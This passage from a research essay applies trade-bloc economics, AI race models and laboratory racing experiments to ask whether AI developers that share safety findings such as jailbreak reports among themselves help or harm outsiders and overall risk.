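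The assumption that members care only about profit is unrealistic for governments, but less so for companies. Suppose two developers exchange jailbreaks, their chatbots become more reliable than a third developer's, and some of the third developer's customers switch to them. If the two then shared jailbreaks with the third as well, they could lose those customers.

The result is weaker if governments also care about consumers. In Baldwin's model of this case, which has many small producers, members refuse free trade only if tariffs were already low, below about 9% of the free-trade price with his numbers. When tariffs are low, opening the remaining markets brings little benefit, so the advantage over the outsider matters more. Panagariya describes a similar result by Caroline Freund. By the same logic, developers that already publish most of their safety work might be reluctant to publish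 the rest.

Members may also refuse outsiders without wanting to harm them. In a 1997 model by Philip Levy, similar countries form a bloc and get much of the extra product variety that free trade would bring, while avoiding most of the disruption to wages. Voters then see little reason to extend free trade beyond the bloc. Similarly, if three leading developers make most of the useful safety discoveries, they can get most of the benefit by sharing among themselves. Admitting ten small companies would add few discoveries but create ten more places that could leak.

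The table also shows how side agreements can open a closed group. If A signs a separate agreement with C, both their firms earn more, and B can't prevent it. B and C then gain by signing with each other, which produces the free trade that A and B would have voted down. If A's government foresaw this, it might not sign with C, because its firm ends up with 1,875, less than the 2,025 it earned while C was excluded. Baldwin notes that members of free trade areas can normally make such side deals, but members of customs unions can't. For AI developers, the equivalent question is whether a member may send its own findings to an outsider or needs the whole group's permission.

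### Why members may open up without admitting anyone

In the table, A and B keep their tariff on C at 20 after they sign. In Emanuel Ornelas's model, from *Endogenous free trade agreements and the multilateral trading system*, governments decide both whether to sign an agreement and what tariff to set on outsiders. A few large firms compete, and politics influences trade policy. Members cut their tariffs on outsiders so much that trade between the two groups grows and the outsiders gain.

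The firms in the table illustrate part of the reason. Before the agreement, A's tariff protects its firm from two foreign competitors and adds 600 to the firm's profit at home. Afterwards, B's firm sells in A tariff-free, so the tariff protects A's firm only from C's. It now adds 275 to the firm's profit, which gives the firm less reason to lobby for the tariff.

Ornelas (2005), in *Rent destruction and the political viability of free trade agreements*, argues that an agreement can be politically impossible because it would destroy gains created by lobbying. If so, some agreements that would have led to lower tariffs on outsiders are never signed.

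Secrecy in AI is the equivalent of protection in trade. If a company has already shared a jailbreak with its two strongest competitors, hiding it from a fourth developer preserves only a small part of its lead. The company might decide that the credit for publishing is worth more. It can act on that decision only if each company controls the release of its own findings, as each member of a free trade area sets its own tariffs on outsiders. A confidentiality agreement that required everyone's consent would make publishing harder.

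Baldwin describes a slower way for openness to build on itself, which he calls the juggernaut. When countries cut tariffs, exporters grow and firms that compete with imports shrink, so the next cut meets less resistance. An agreement between a few countries can start this process. A safety-sharing arrangement might similarly lead an AI company to create a team to exchange safety material, and that team would probably argue for exchanging more.

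However, treating outsiders well gives them less reason to join. *Should the WTO require free trade agreements to eliminate internal tariffs?* (Saggi, Wong and Yildiz, 2018) uses a three-country model in which members that must abolish tariffs on each other also lower their tariffs on the outsider. The outsider then has less to gain from an agreement with them, and worldwide free trade becomes less likely. So the effect Ornelas describes weakens the pressure to join that drives Baldwin's domino effect.

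Whether outsiders join matters less if the aim is to reduce overall risk rather than to enlarge the group. An outsider that receives a warning and fixes its chatbot is safer even if it never joins. But if it stays outside, members don't see its own findings.

### When the members are competing companies

*Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch, 1995) is about companies rather than countries. The companies first form associations that lower their costs, such as research joint ventures or groups with common standards, and then compete for customers. Assuming linear demand, Bloch finds that the associations that form are unequal and inefficient.

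An invented example shows why. Five firms sell the same product at a price of 180 minus total sales. Each firm's cost per unit starts at 60 and falls by 6 for each member of its association, including itself. If two firms are outside the main association, they form their own.

| Size of main association | Member's cost | Member's profit | Outsider's cost | Outsider's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
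| Three | 42 | 625 | 48 | 361 | 67 |
| Four | 36 | 729 | 54 | 81 | 63 |
| Five | 30 | 625 | none | none | 55 |

Members do best when the group has four firms. Admitting a fifth would cut their costs from 36 to 30, but it would also cut the newcomer's costs from 54 to 30, making it a much stronger competitor. Buyers would be better off if the fifth firm joined, because the price would fall from 63 to 55.

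The same calculation works for any number of identical firms, $n$. If they split into associations of $k$ and $n-k$, a member of the first one sells the most when

$$k-\frac{k^2+(n-k)^2}{n+1}$$

is as large as possible. The first term comes from the member's own savings, and the second from the savings of all the firms it competes with, including itself. The best size is $k=(3n+1)/4$, or about three-quarters of the industry. With nine firms, seven would join together and leave two out. The fraction depends on every new member saving the others as much as the last one did. That seems doubtful for AI safety, where the tenth company to look for jailbreaks will probably find many that the others already know.

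How large a group grows depends heavily on whether its members can refuse applicants. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Joint Ventures with Efficiency Gains*, assumes identical firms whose costs fall as their venture grows. If any firm may join, the stable outcome is a single venture for the whole industry. If members can restrict entry, that outcome is typically not stable, because members of a large venture want to keep their rivals' costs high. In an example with five firms, four of them in a venture, the fifth would raise its profit from 81 to 625 by joining, and under open membership the others couldn't stop it. No firm would then want to leave alone, because its profit would fall back to 81.

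Unlike these firms, AI developers can be hurt by an outsider's accident, which is a reason to admit a rival. Admitting the fifth firm lowers each member's profit by 104, so a member would gain overall if admission reduced its own expected losses from such an accident by more than 104.

Bloch's and Yi's results also change if outsiders benefit from the group. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, find that agreements that benefit outsiders are easier to sustain when members control entry. One reason is that outsiders can't join without members' consent, so fewer moves could upset the group.

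*Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* reaches a similar conclusion about research. When a lot of knowledge leaks to other companies, exclusive membership leads to more research spending across the industry than open membership. A group that included everyone would be best for society but rarely forms under either rule, because companies would rather benefit from other companies' research without paying for it. The paper suggests that governments subsidize basic research that spreads easily.

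The better membership rule may depend on the kind of safety material being shared. A jailbreak report is of little help to outsiders that don't receive it, which favours open entry. Research findings are harder to keep private, so a group that wants its members to fund the research may need to offer them something that non-funders don't get.

### Rules that could keep a group open

Yi's results favour letting in any developer that meets published criteria. If members still vote on each applicant, though, they can turn down a qualified competitor. They can also write criteria that competitors can't meet, such as a minimum computing budget. A company that wants to misuse the material might meet the criteria, so a group that shares dangerous details would also need to check applicants for that intent.

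An entry fee could compensate members for helping a competitor. In the five-firm example, admitting the last firm costs the other four 416 in total and earns it 544, so any fee between those amounts leaves all five better off. Baldwin doubts that payments can solve the problem for countries, which don't normally make huge transfers to each other, but companies routinely pay each other. Still, Yi finds that side payments don't remove the strategic motive to restrict membership. In the example, no fee would work if the savings from membership were so large that exclusion almost drove the fifth firm out of the market, because the members would then gain more from excluding it than it could earn by joining.

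The group could also require outsiders to contribute safety findings to join, which would discourage developers from taking without giving. Unfortunately, the developers with the least safety research would have the least to offer. A flat fee is also hardest on small companies.

Another option is to release material to outsiders automatically after a delay. None of these models includes such a rule, but Krishna's reasoning supports it. Members resist opening up because they would lose an advantage, and they have less reason to defend an advantage that will soon expire. If they agree to the release date when they join, they don't need to vote for openness later, when they have something to lose.

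Suppose members can fix a jailbreak in a week, but attackers could use it for a year if nobody did. Releasing it after a month would give members a three-week lead and let outsiders protect themselves for most of the year. If the delay were much shorter, developers might wait for the free version instead of joining, as the model by Saggi and colleagues would suggest. The group should also send the jailbreak to outside developers before publishing anything, so that they can fix their chatbots before attackers read about it.

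## Models of competing developers when only some share safety work

A sharing arrangement can affect how carefully an outsider works as well as what it knows. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and two of them share safety material that halves their risk. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the accidents are independent.

| Situation | Each member's risk | Outsider's risk | Overall risk |
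|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Two developers share | 5% | 10% | 18.8% |
| All three share | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Two share and the outsider becomes less careful | 5% | 19.2% | 27.1% |

Sharing between two developers brings about two-thirds of the benefit of sharing among all three, as long as the outsider stays as careful as before. (Dropping the assumption of independence can lower the total. If the two members relied on the same filter and always failed together, overall risk would be 14.5% instead of 18.8%, although each of their accidents would involve two companies at once.)

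The table can't show whether the outsider will become less careful. For that we need a race model, in which developers compete to be first and choose how much safety to give up for speed. Most race models treat all developers alike, so applying them to a group with an outsider takes some extra work.

### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race that works as follows:

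1. Each of $n$ developers has a capability, $c$, which is a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A developer's score is $c-s$, and the one with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.
5. A developer gets 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if a competitor's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

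$e$ measures enmity. If it is 0, developers don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a competitor's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A high $\mu$ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any developer's capability, including their own. All developers then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss are equal when

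$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. At this level no developer would gain by changing only its own choice, so it is an equilibrium. With two developers and both $\mu$ and $e$ equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. A third developer raises that to two-thirds. Halving enmity in the race between two developers makes them completely safe.

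Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two developers, $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither developer knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A developer that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When all capabilities are known, only the gap between the top two developers matters. A leader ahead by $\Delta$ chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1.

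No developer shares anything in this model, but one can work out how capability spillover would change the last case. Suppose $e$ is 0.5 and three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The leader is ahead by 0.4, so its safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If it shares material with the second developer and raises that developer's capability to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%. The third developer's exclusion makes no difference. If the leader shares with the third developer instead, and as a result the leader's capability rises to 1.0 and the third developer's to 0.5, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to zero. In this model, then, sharing within a group reduces risk if it widens the gap between first and second place, including by leaving an outsider far behind.

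This conclusion depends on step 4, which assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. A real developer whose chatbot ranks third can still have an accident, and criminals can still misuse its chatbot. The basic model therefore leaves out most of the risk that an outsider adds.

Armstrong and colleagues favour sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, and they suggest encouraging developers to merge. If two of the three developers in the first example merged, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 50%. A sharing arrangement doesn't reduce the number of developers in the race, because its members remain competitors. Members may also come to trust each other more without trusting the outsider more. The model can't represent this because enmity is the same between every pair of developers, though Armstrong and colleagues mention varying it as a possible refinement.

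### What the outsider knows about its position

In the basic model, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first one wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when $m$ is 5 and a 73% chance when it is 10. Higher values usually make the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then adds more to a developer's chance of winning.

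Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when both can see that one is far ahead, but they cut corners to win when they can see that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive. In one of their examples, the ranking switches when $m$ is about 6.

Two historical cases suggest that a laggard is most dangerous when it knows it is weak but has to guess how strong the others are, though they only illustrate the model and don't test it. In the missile race of the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. US officials believed they were far behind but didn't know the true gap, so they rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Under the Nuclear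 Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, and they accept help with peaceful nuclear technology instead of racing.

Members of a sharing arrangement that test each other's models learn roughly how capable those models are, while an outsider sees only what they release. Publishing the members' capabilities might persuade a weak outsider to stop hurrying, but it could make an outsider that is close behind hurry more. The model of competition has only two competing states and gives both the same information, so it can't show what happens when two of three competitors know about each other and the third is guessing.

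Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend the model so that the loser can cause a disaster too, making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. When neither state knows any capabilities and $e$ is 0.9, both states choose a safety level only 55% as high if the two count equally as they do if only the winner's counts. Each state has less reason to be safe because it gets less of the benefit of its own safety. This version is more realistic, since an accident at any AI developer adds to overall risk, and its results are worse for members as well as outsiders.

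The effect of the gap depends on how hostile the competitors are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, if the two competitors are only moderately adversarial or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result from the same three researchers, in which a larger gap lowers risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. So a group that pulls ahead may make the race safer if its competitor is friendly, but more dangerous if its competitor is very hostile.

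### Sharing in return for leaving the race

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager studied a more direct use of sharing in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. A leader offers a laggard some of its discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

An invented example shows why both might accept. The prize is worth 100, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and racing carries a 20% risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. The leader can expect 64 and the laggard 16. If the laggard leaves, the leader can slow down until the risk is only 5%, which raises its expected payoff to 95. If the leader gave the laggard technology worth between 16 and 31, and lost the same amount by doing so, both would be better off because the risk of disaster is lower.

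The pact has no outside enforcer, so it lasts only if the laggard prefers continued sharing to restarting the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* summarises the result as requiring that the two developers not be too close in capability. This makes sense because a developer just behind the leader has a good chance of winning and would want a lot in return for giving up that chance.

Today's sharing arrangements are very different from the pact. Members of the Frontier Model Forum receive each other's material without leaving any race, and the developers furthest behind mostly receive nothing. The pact would also be harder to arrange if there were a third developer. If the leader made a deal for one competitor to leave while another kept racing, the leader couldn't slow down as much, so it would have less to offer.

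### When developers spend safety on speed

In the table at the start of this section, members use the shared material to halve their risk. They could instead use it to release sooner. If a developer needs ten weeks of testing to reduce its risk to 10%, and a partner's tests let it do so in five, it can use the other five weeks for more testing or release its model early.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always make AI systems safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why they might not. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems behave as intended and share it with every company. Systems are now safer at any given level of performance, but each company can also build a more powerful system at the risk it used to accept, and competition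 pushes it to do so. Economists call this risk compensation. Cyclists who ride faster because they wear helmets usually keep some of the safety benefit, but competition between developers can eliminate all of it and, in unusual versions of the model, increase total risk.

Risk compensation doesn't happen when a company is already at its performance boundary, where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, because the company can't trade the added safety for performance. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be at this boundary already. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, and that small improvements may be wasted on companies that are somewhat careful.

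If this is right, groups that admit only careful developers, as the Frontier Model Forum does, share safety work with the companies most likely to use it to go faster and exclude the reckless developers most likely to become safer. In the three-developer example, if members use half of their improvement to gain speed, their risk falls to 7.5% instead of 5%, and overall risk is 23% instead of 18.8%. The outsider also faces faster competitors. The argument assumes that safety material doesn't push the performance boundary outward. If it did, through capability spillover, even a reckless developer would take some of the benefit as speed.

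*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* looks at cheaper computing power rather than cheaper safety work, but its equations show when extra resources end up as speed. A developer divides its computing power between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids an accident, so a 10% risk means $s = 9$. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies $s$ by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.5, this doubling lowers a 10% risk to 8.5% if $\theta$ is 0.5, but raises it to 11.7% if $\theta$ is 1.5. Among identical competitors, cheaper computing improves safety only if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$.

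A small discount for one developer can increase risk, because it strengthens the recipient and can push its competitor to cut corners. A large enough discount can greatly reduce risk, because it leaves the competitor with little hope of winning, and the recipient can then be very safe without losing its lead. So a group that gives its members a modest advantage could be more dangerous than one that gives them an overwhelming advantage. However, the model fixes the value of the prize, so a developer with a secure lead has no reason to keep improving its product, whereas real companies earn more from better products even when they are far ahead.

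The same paper finds that helping a much more careful developer often improves safety, but this result is reliable only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. It does not hold in general when every developer has its own independent risk, which is how overall risk works. The opposite finding, that help often does more good when it goes to the less careful developer, applies when "careful" means having more to lose from a disaster rather than believing that safety is hard to achieve. All these results come from solving the model numerically for many parameter values, so they are patterns in the computed cases rather than proven theorems.

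### Slowing down with an outsider in the race

Several models from 2026 address whether competing developers can hold back. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total toward speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market exceeds the critical size. Shared safety work frees up members' resources, so by this reasoning it should speed them up in a market of any size.

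Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh give more hopeful results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a constant speed $g$, and a firm's maximum speed is 1. There is no danger unless a firm gets ahead of safety research, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and falls at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

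Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance ahead of safety research, and firms start level with safety research and base their choices only on current positions. If the hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is the only possible outcome. If the hazard is above $(1-g)\alpha$, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. Between these two values, firms may either race or keep pace. The table uses $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$.

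| Speed of safety research | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What firms do if the hazard is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Race |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Race or keep pace with safety |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Keep pace with safety |

Faster safety research thus encourages restraint here, rather than haste as it does under risk compensation, because firms can match their speed to that of safety research and give up less growth by doing so when it moves quickly. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, firms may still race at some hazards, however fast safety research gets.

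In this model, both firms benefit equally from safety research, as if all of it were published. Under a selective sharing arrangement, safety would advance faster for members than for the outsider. The model doesn't cover that case, and the result is hard to predict because members would be holding back partly to avoid a disaster that the outsider could still cause.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that cannot resume development once they stop, and the risk comes from advancing the technology rather than using it. A firm continues if, for example, another month of development would raise its future profits by 4% and carry a 3% risk of disaster. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it wants to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by that point. The same holds for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the others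 will see it and stop in turn.

The result can fail if news travels slowly, because with long delays there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other is fairly likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both would rather have stopped. Faster news sometimes makes this worse, since a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

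A sharing arrangement could improve both information and trust between members. But the reasoning for holding back has to cover every firm that could advance the technology, including the outsider. If two members can monitor each other perfectly but don't know what a third developer is doing, they may well keep going for fear of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a related reason to worry about secrecy. The longer a firm can hide its new models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for the two to hold back.

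Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers sharing research on capabilities instead of safety. Three labs choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable, while their safety effort is fixed. When they race, they pass through a dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. If the labs raced but spent a quarter of all computing power on safety, the chance would still be 54%. These numbers describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also reports results for 25%.

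If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead by doing research and each lab's discoveries make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. This is surprising, because capability spillover is normally an argument against sharing. But the result depends on every lab publishing. If only two of three labs shared their capability findings with each other, they would stop competing with each other but still race the third, perhaps faster than before. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its competitors slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. A small group that agreed to hold back would probably face the same problem.

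Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more strongly correlated. Sharing safety work could add to this risk, because members that adopt the same tests and filters may make their products more correlated. They also find the opposite danger, that companies wait too long because they hope to learn from a competitor's experience.

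### What members' lower costs do to an outsider

Economists have studied shared research for decades, mostly as a way to cut costs. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. Some of each firm's research leaks to the other. If more than half leaks, the firms do more research when they set their budgets together than separately, because a firm acting alone doesn't want to help its competitor.

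Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, extended this to any number of firms. When firms share all their results but still choose their own budgets, they do less research than if they shared nothing, since each can rely on the others. When firms compete by choosing how much to sell, firms and customers together do best if the firms share results and set budgets jointly. AI developers that exchange safety findings but decide separately how much to spend on safety may also be tempted to rely on each other's work, so we can't assume that sharing will halve their risk.

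In both models, every firm takes part in the arrangement, so there is no outsider, but it's easy to add one to the market they describe. Suppose three firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus total sales, and each has a cost of 20 per unit. Each sells 20 units and earns 400. If two of them pool their research and cut their unit costs to 12, each sells 24 units and earns 576, while the outsider sells 16 and earns 256.

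The outsider also has less reason to do its own research. Cutting its unit cost by 1 would have raised its profit by about 31 before the others pooled their research, but would now raise it by about 25, because the saving applies to fewer sales. If safety work pays for itself by making each customer cheaper to serve, for example by reducing the number of incidents to clean up, the outsider will do less of it.

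Leaks from the group reduce the harm to the outsider. If two-thirds of the members' saving reaches the outsider, which in this example lowers its cost to about 14.7, its sales don't change. Research findings leak more easily than jailbreak reports, so a group that shares mostly findings should take fewer sales from outsiders.

*Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026) models something closer to a race. Competitors can form technological partnerships that lower the cost of effort only for the partners, so some competitors can be left out. The paper covers which partnerships form and who wins, but not accidents.

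### Letting the outsider choose

The table shows which models allow some developers to receive help that others don't.

| Model | What developers receive | Can some go without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Knowledge of capabilities | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Knowledge of capabilities | No |
| *The IAEA Solution* | The leader's discoveries | Yes, but the recipient gives up part of the race |
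| Modeling Cooperation | A safety breakthrough | No |
| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | Cheaper computing power | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Steady progress in safety research | No |
| Gan, open-source case | Capability findings | No |
| Kamien, Muller and Zang | Cost-saving research | No |
| *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* | Cheaper effort | Yes |

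None of these models has two developers sharing safety work while a third, without access to it, decides how careful to be. A small example can at least show what that developer's decision depends on.

The three-developer example can be extended by letting the outsider choose between working carefully, with a 10% risk of an accident, and working hastily, with a 25% risk. Winning the race is worth 100 to the outsider and an accident reduces its payoff by 30, so its expected payoff is $100q-30p$, where $q$ is its probability of winning and $p$ is its probability of an accident. The extended example also assumes that the shared material saves the members time, so they get faster as well as safer.

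| | Chance of winning if careful | Expected payoff | Chance of winning if hasty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the others share | 33.3% | 30.3 | 36% | 28.5 |
| After the others share | 22% | 19 | 30% | 22.5 |

When nobody shares, the outsider does better by being careful, and overall risk is 27.1%. Once the other developers share among themselves, the outsider does better by rushing, and overall risk rises to 32.3%. If the shared material made members safer but no faster, the outsider's chances would stay as they were in the first row, so it would remain careful and overall risk would fall to 18.8%.

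Haste adds 4.5 to the outsider's accident losses, so it benefits the outsider only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 4.5 percentage points. It raises that chance by 2.7 points before the others share and by 8 points afterwards. The example therefore assumes that haste helps a developer more when it has fallen behind. This could be true if there is a deadline, for example if a government will award a large contract in December. The outsider used to be ready by October without rushing, but the members' faster progress has raised the standard, and now it can be ready in time only by skipping tests.

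Without such a deadline, the assumption is doubtful. In the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a given amount of haste multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by a fixed number. Haste that raised the outsider's chance from 33.3% to 36% would raise it from 22% to only 24.1%. That gain is too small to make up for the accidents, so the outsider would stay careful. I think this version better fits a developer that is well behind in an open-ended market, while the version with a deadline better fits one that has only just lost its place.

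The members might become hasty too. If the shared material also halves the risk of hasty work, from 25% to 12.5%, a hasty member loses only 2.25 from extra accidents. Haste then becomes worthwhile for a gain of 2.7 points in the chance of winning, which wasn't enough before. With both members hasty, overall risk is 31.1% if the outsider is careful and 42.6% if it isn't. Giving the outsider the material doesn't solve this problem, because it then has the same incentive to be hasty as the members. If all three become hasty, overall risk is 33%.

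Even with the deadline, the members would stay careful if an accident cost the developer that caused it more than 36 instead of 30, and the outsider would too if it cost 54. Liability law could raise the cost that much for ordinary accidents, but it would work less well for a disaster too large for the responsible company to pay for.

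## Laboratory experiments on racing and on exclusion from groups

A developer that has fallen behind cuts corners in some race models and stays careful in others. Experiments can at least show what people do in that position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played companies racing to develop a technology. Other experiments test whether members contribute more if the group can expel them, which is the main argument for keeping a sharing group exclusive.

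### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. The rules were:

- Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
- Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
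- The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which made it nine rounds long on average.
- The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

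The three treatments differed only in the maximum. The table shows what each player could expect to earn if both always made the same choice, and how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
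| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was no difference. They added the 10% treatment later, and people chose Unsafe somewhat more often in it. That comparison is shaky because the treatments ran in different months with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% treatment and 23% in the 60% treatment. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age and sex, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

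The rules may explain why even a 90% maximum had so little effect. To win, a player needed only one more Unsafe choice than their opponent. In a nine-round race against a player who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice raised the prize from 50 points to 100 and carried a 10% chance of a setback.

Participants' general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked bolder gambles were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe in the race, but the difference could have been due to chance. If companies are similar, an outsider's reputation for caution may not reliably predict how it will behave under competition.

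### The effect of being behind

The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step by which a participant trailed multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.34 (p = 0.048). Trailing by one step would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%.

This result is fragile because it depends on adjusting for each participant's first-round choice. Without that adjustment, the multiplier falls to 1.27 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). The effect also depends on what the two players have just done. The table below uses the coefficients from the adjusted regression and again starts from a participant who would choose Unsafe half the time.

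| Participant's last choice | Other player's last choice | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 45% |

Participants who had just chosen Unsafe became less likely to choose it again as they fell behind. In a simpler regression that estimated one effect for all participants, the trailing player was slightly less likely to choose Unsafe.

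The confusion arises partly because nobody assigned the players their positions. A player falls behind by choosing Safe more often than the other player, so cautious people tend to end up behind, and they probably stay cautious. Adjusting for players' first choices removes only part of this problem. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their results as cause and effect.

The extra risk-taking by people who were behind also has a less worrying explanation. Only winners could suffer a setback, and Unsafe always earned more points in the current round, so a participant who had given up on winning could choose it without risking anything. An AI company in third place could still suffer a setback from taking risks.

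The effect, if real, may be small. In the earlier example with three developers, haste raises the outsider's risk of an accident from 10% to 25%. Making the outsider 7 percentage points more likely to be hasty would therefore add about one percentage point to its risk, whereas sharing between the other two lowered overall risk by about eight. The experiment gives some reason, though not much, to worry that a group that pulled several steps ahead could have a larger effect.

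The other player's last choice was a stronger predictor. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if they had seen the other player choose Unsafe. Part of this difference may come from pairs that took more risks throughout the game, since the ratio falls to 1.3 (p = 0.057) in a regression that allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking.

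If companies copy each other in this way, an outsider's behaviour will depend on how members use the time they save by sharing safety tests. Members might spend it on more testing, and the outsider might do the same. But outsiders mostly see release dates. In the experiment, a player who moved faster had always taken a risk, whereas a member of a sharing group can release sooner because a partner has already done some of the testing. An outsider that wrongly concludes the member skipped safety tests might start skipping them itself.

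### The threat of expulsion

Experiments on exclusion usually use a public goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, regardless of who paid in. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each person earns more by contributing nothing. AI developers face a similar problem when they would like to receive each other's safety findings without paying for their own research.

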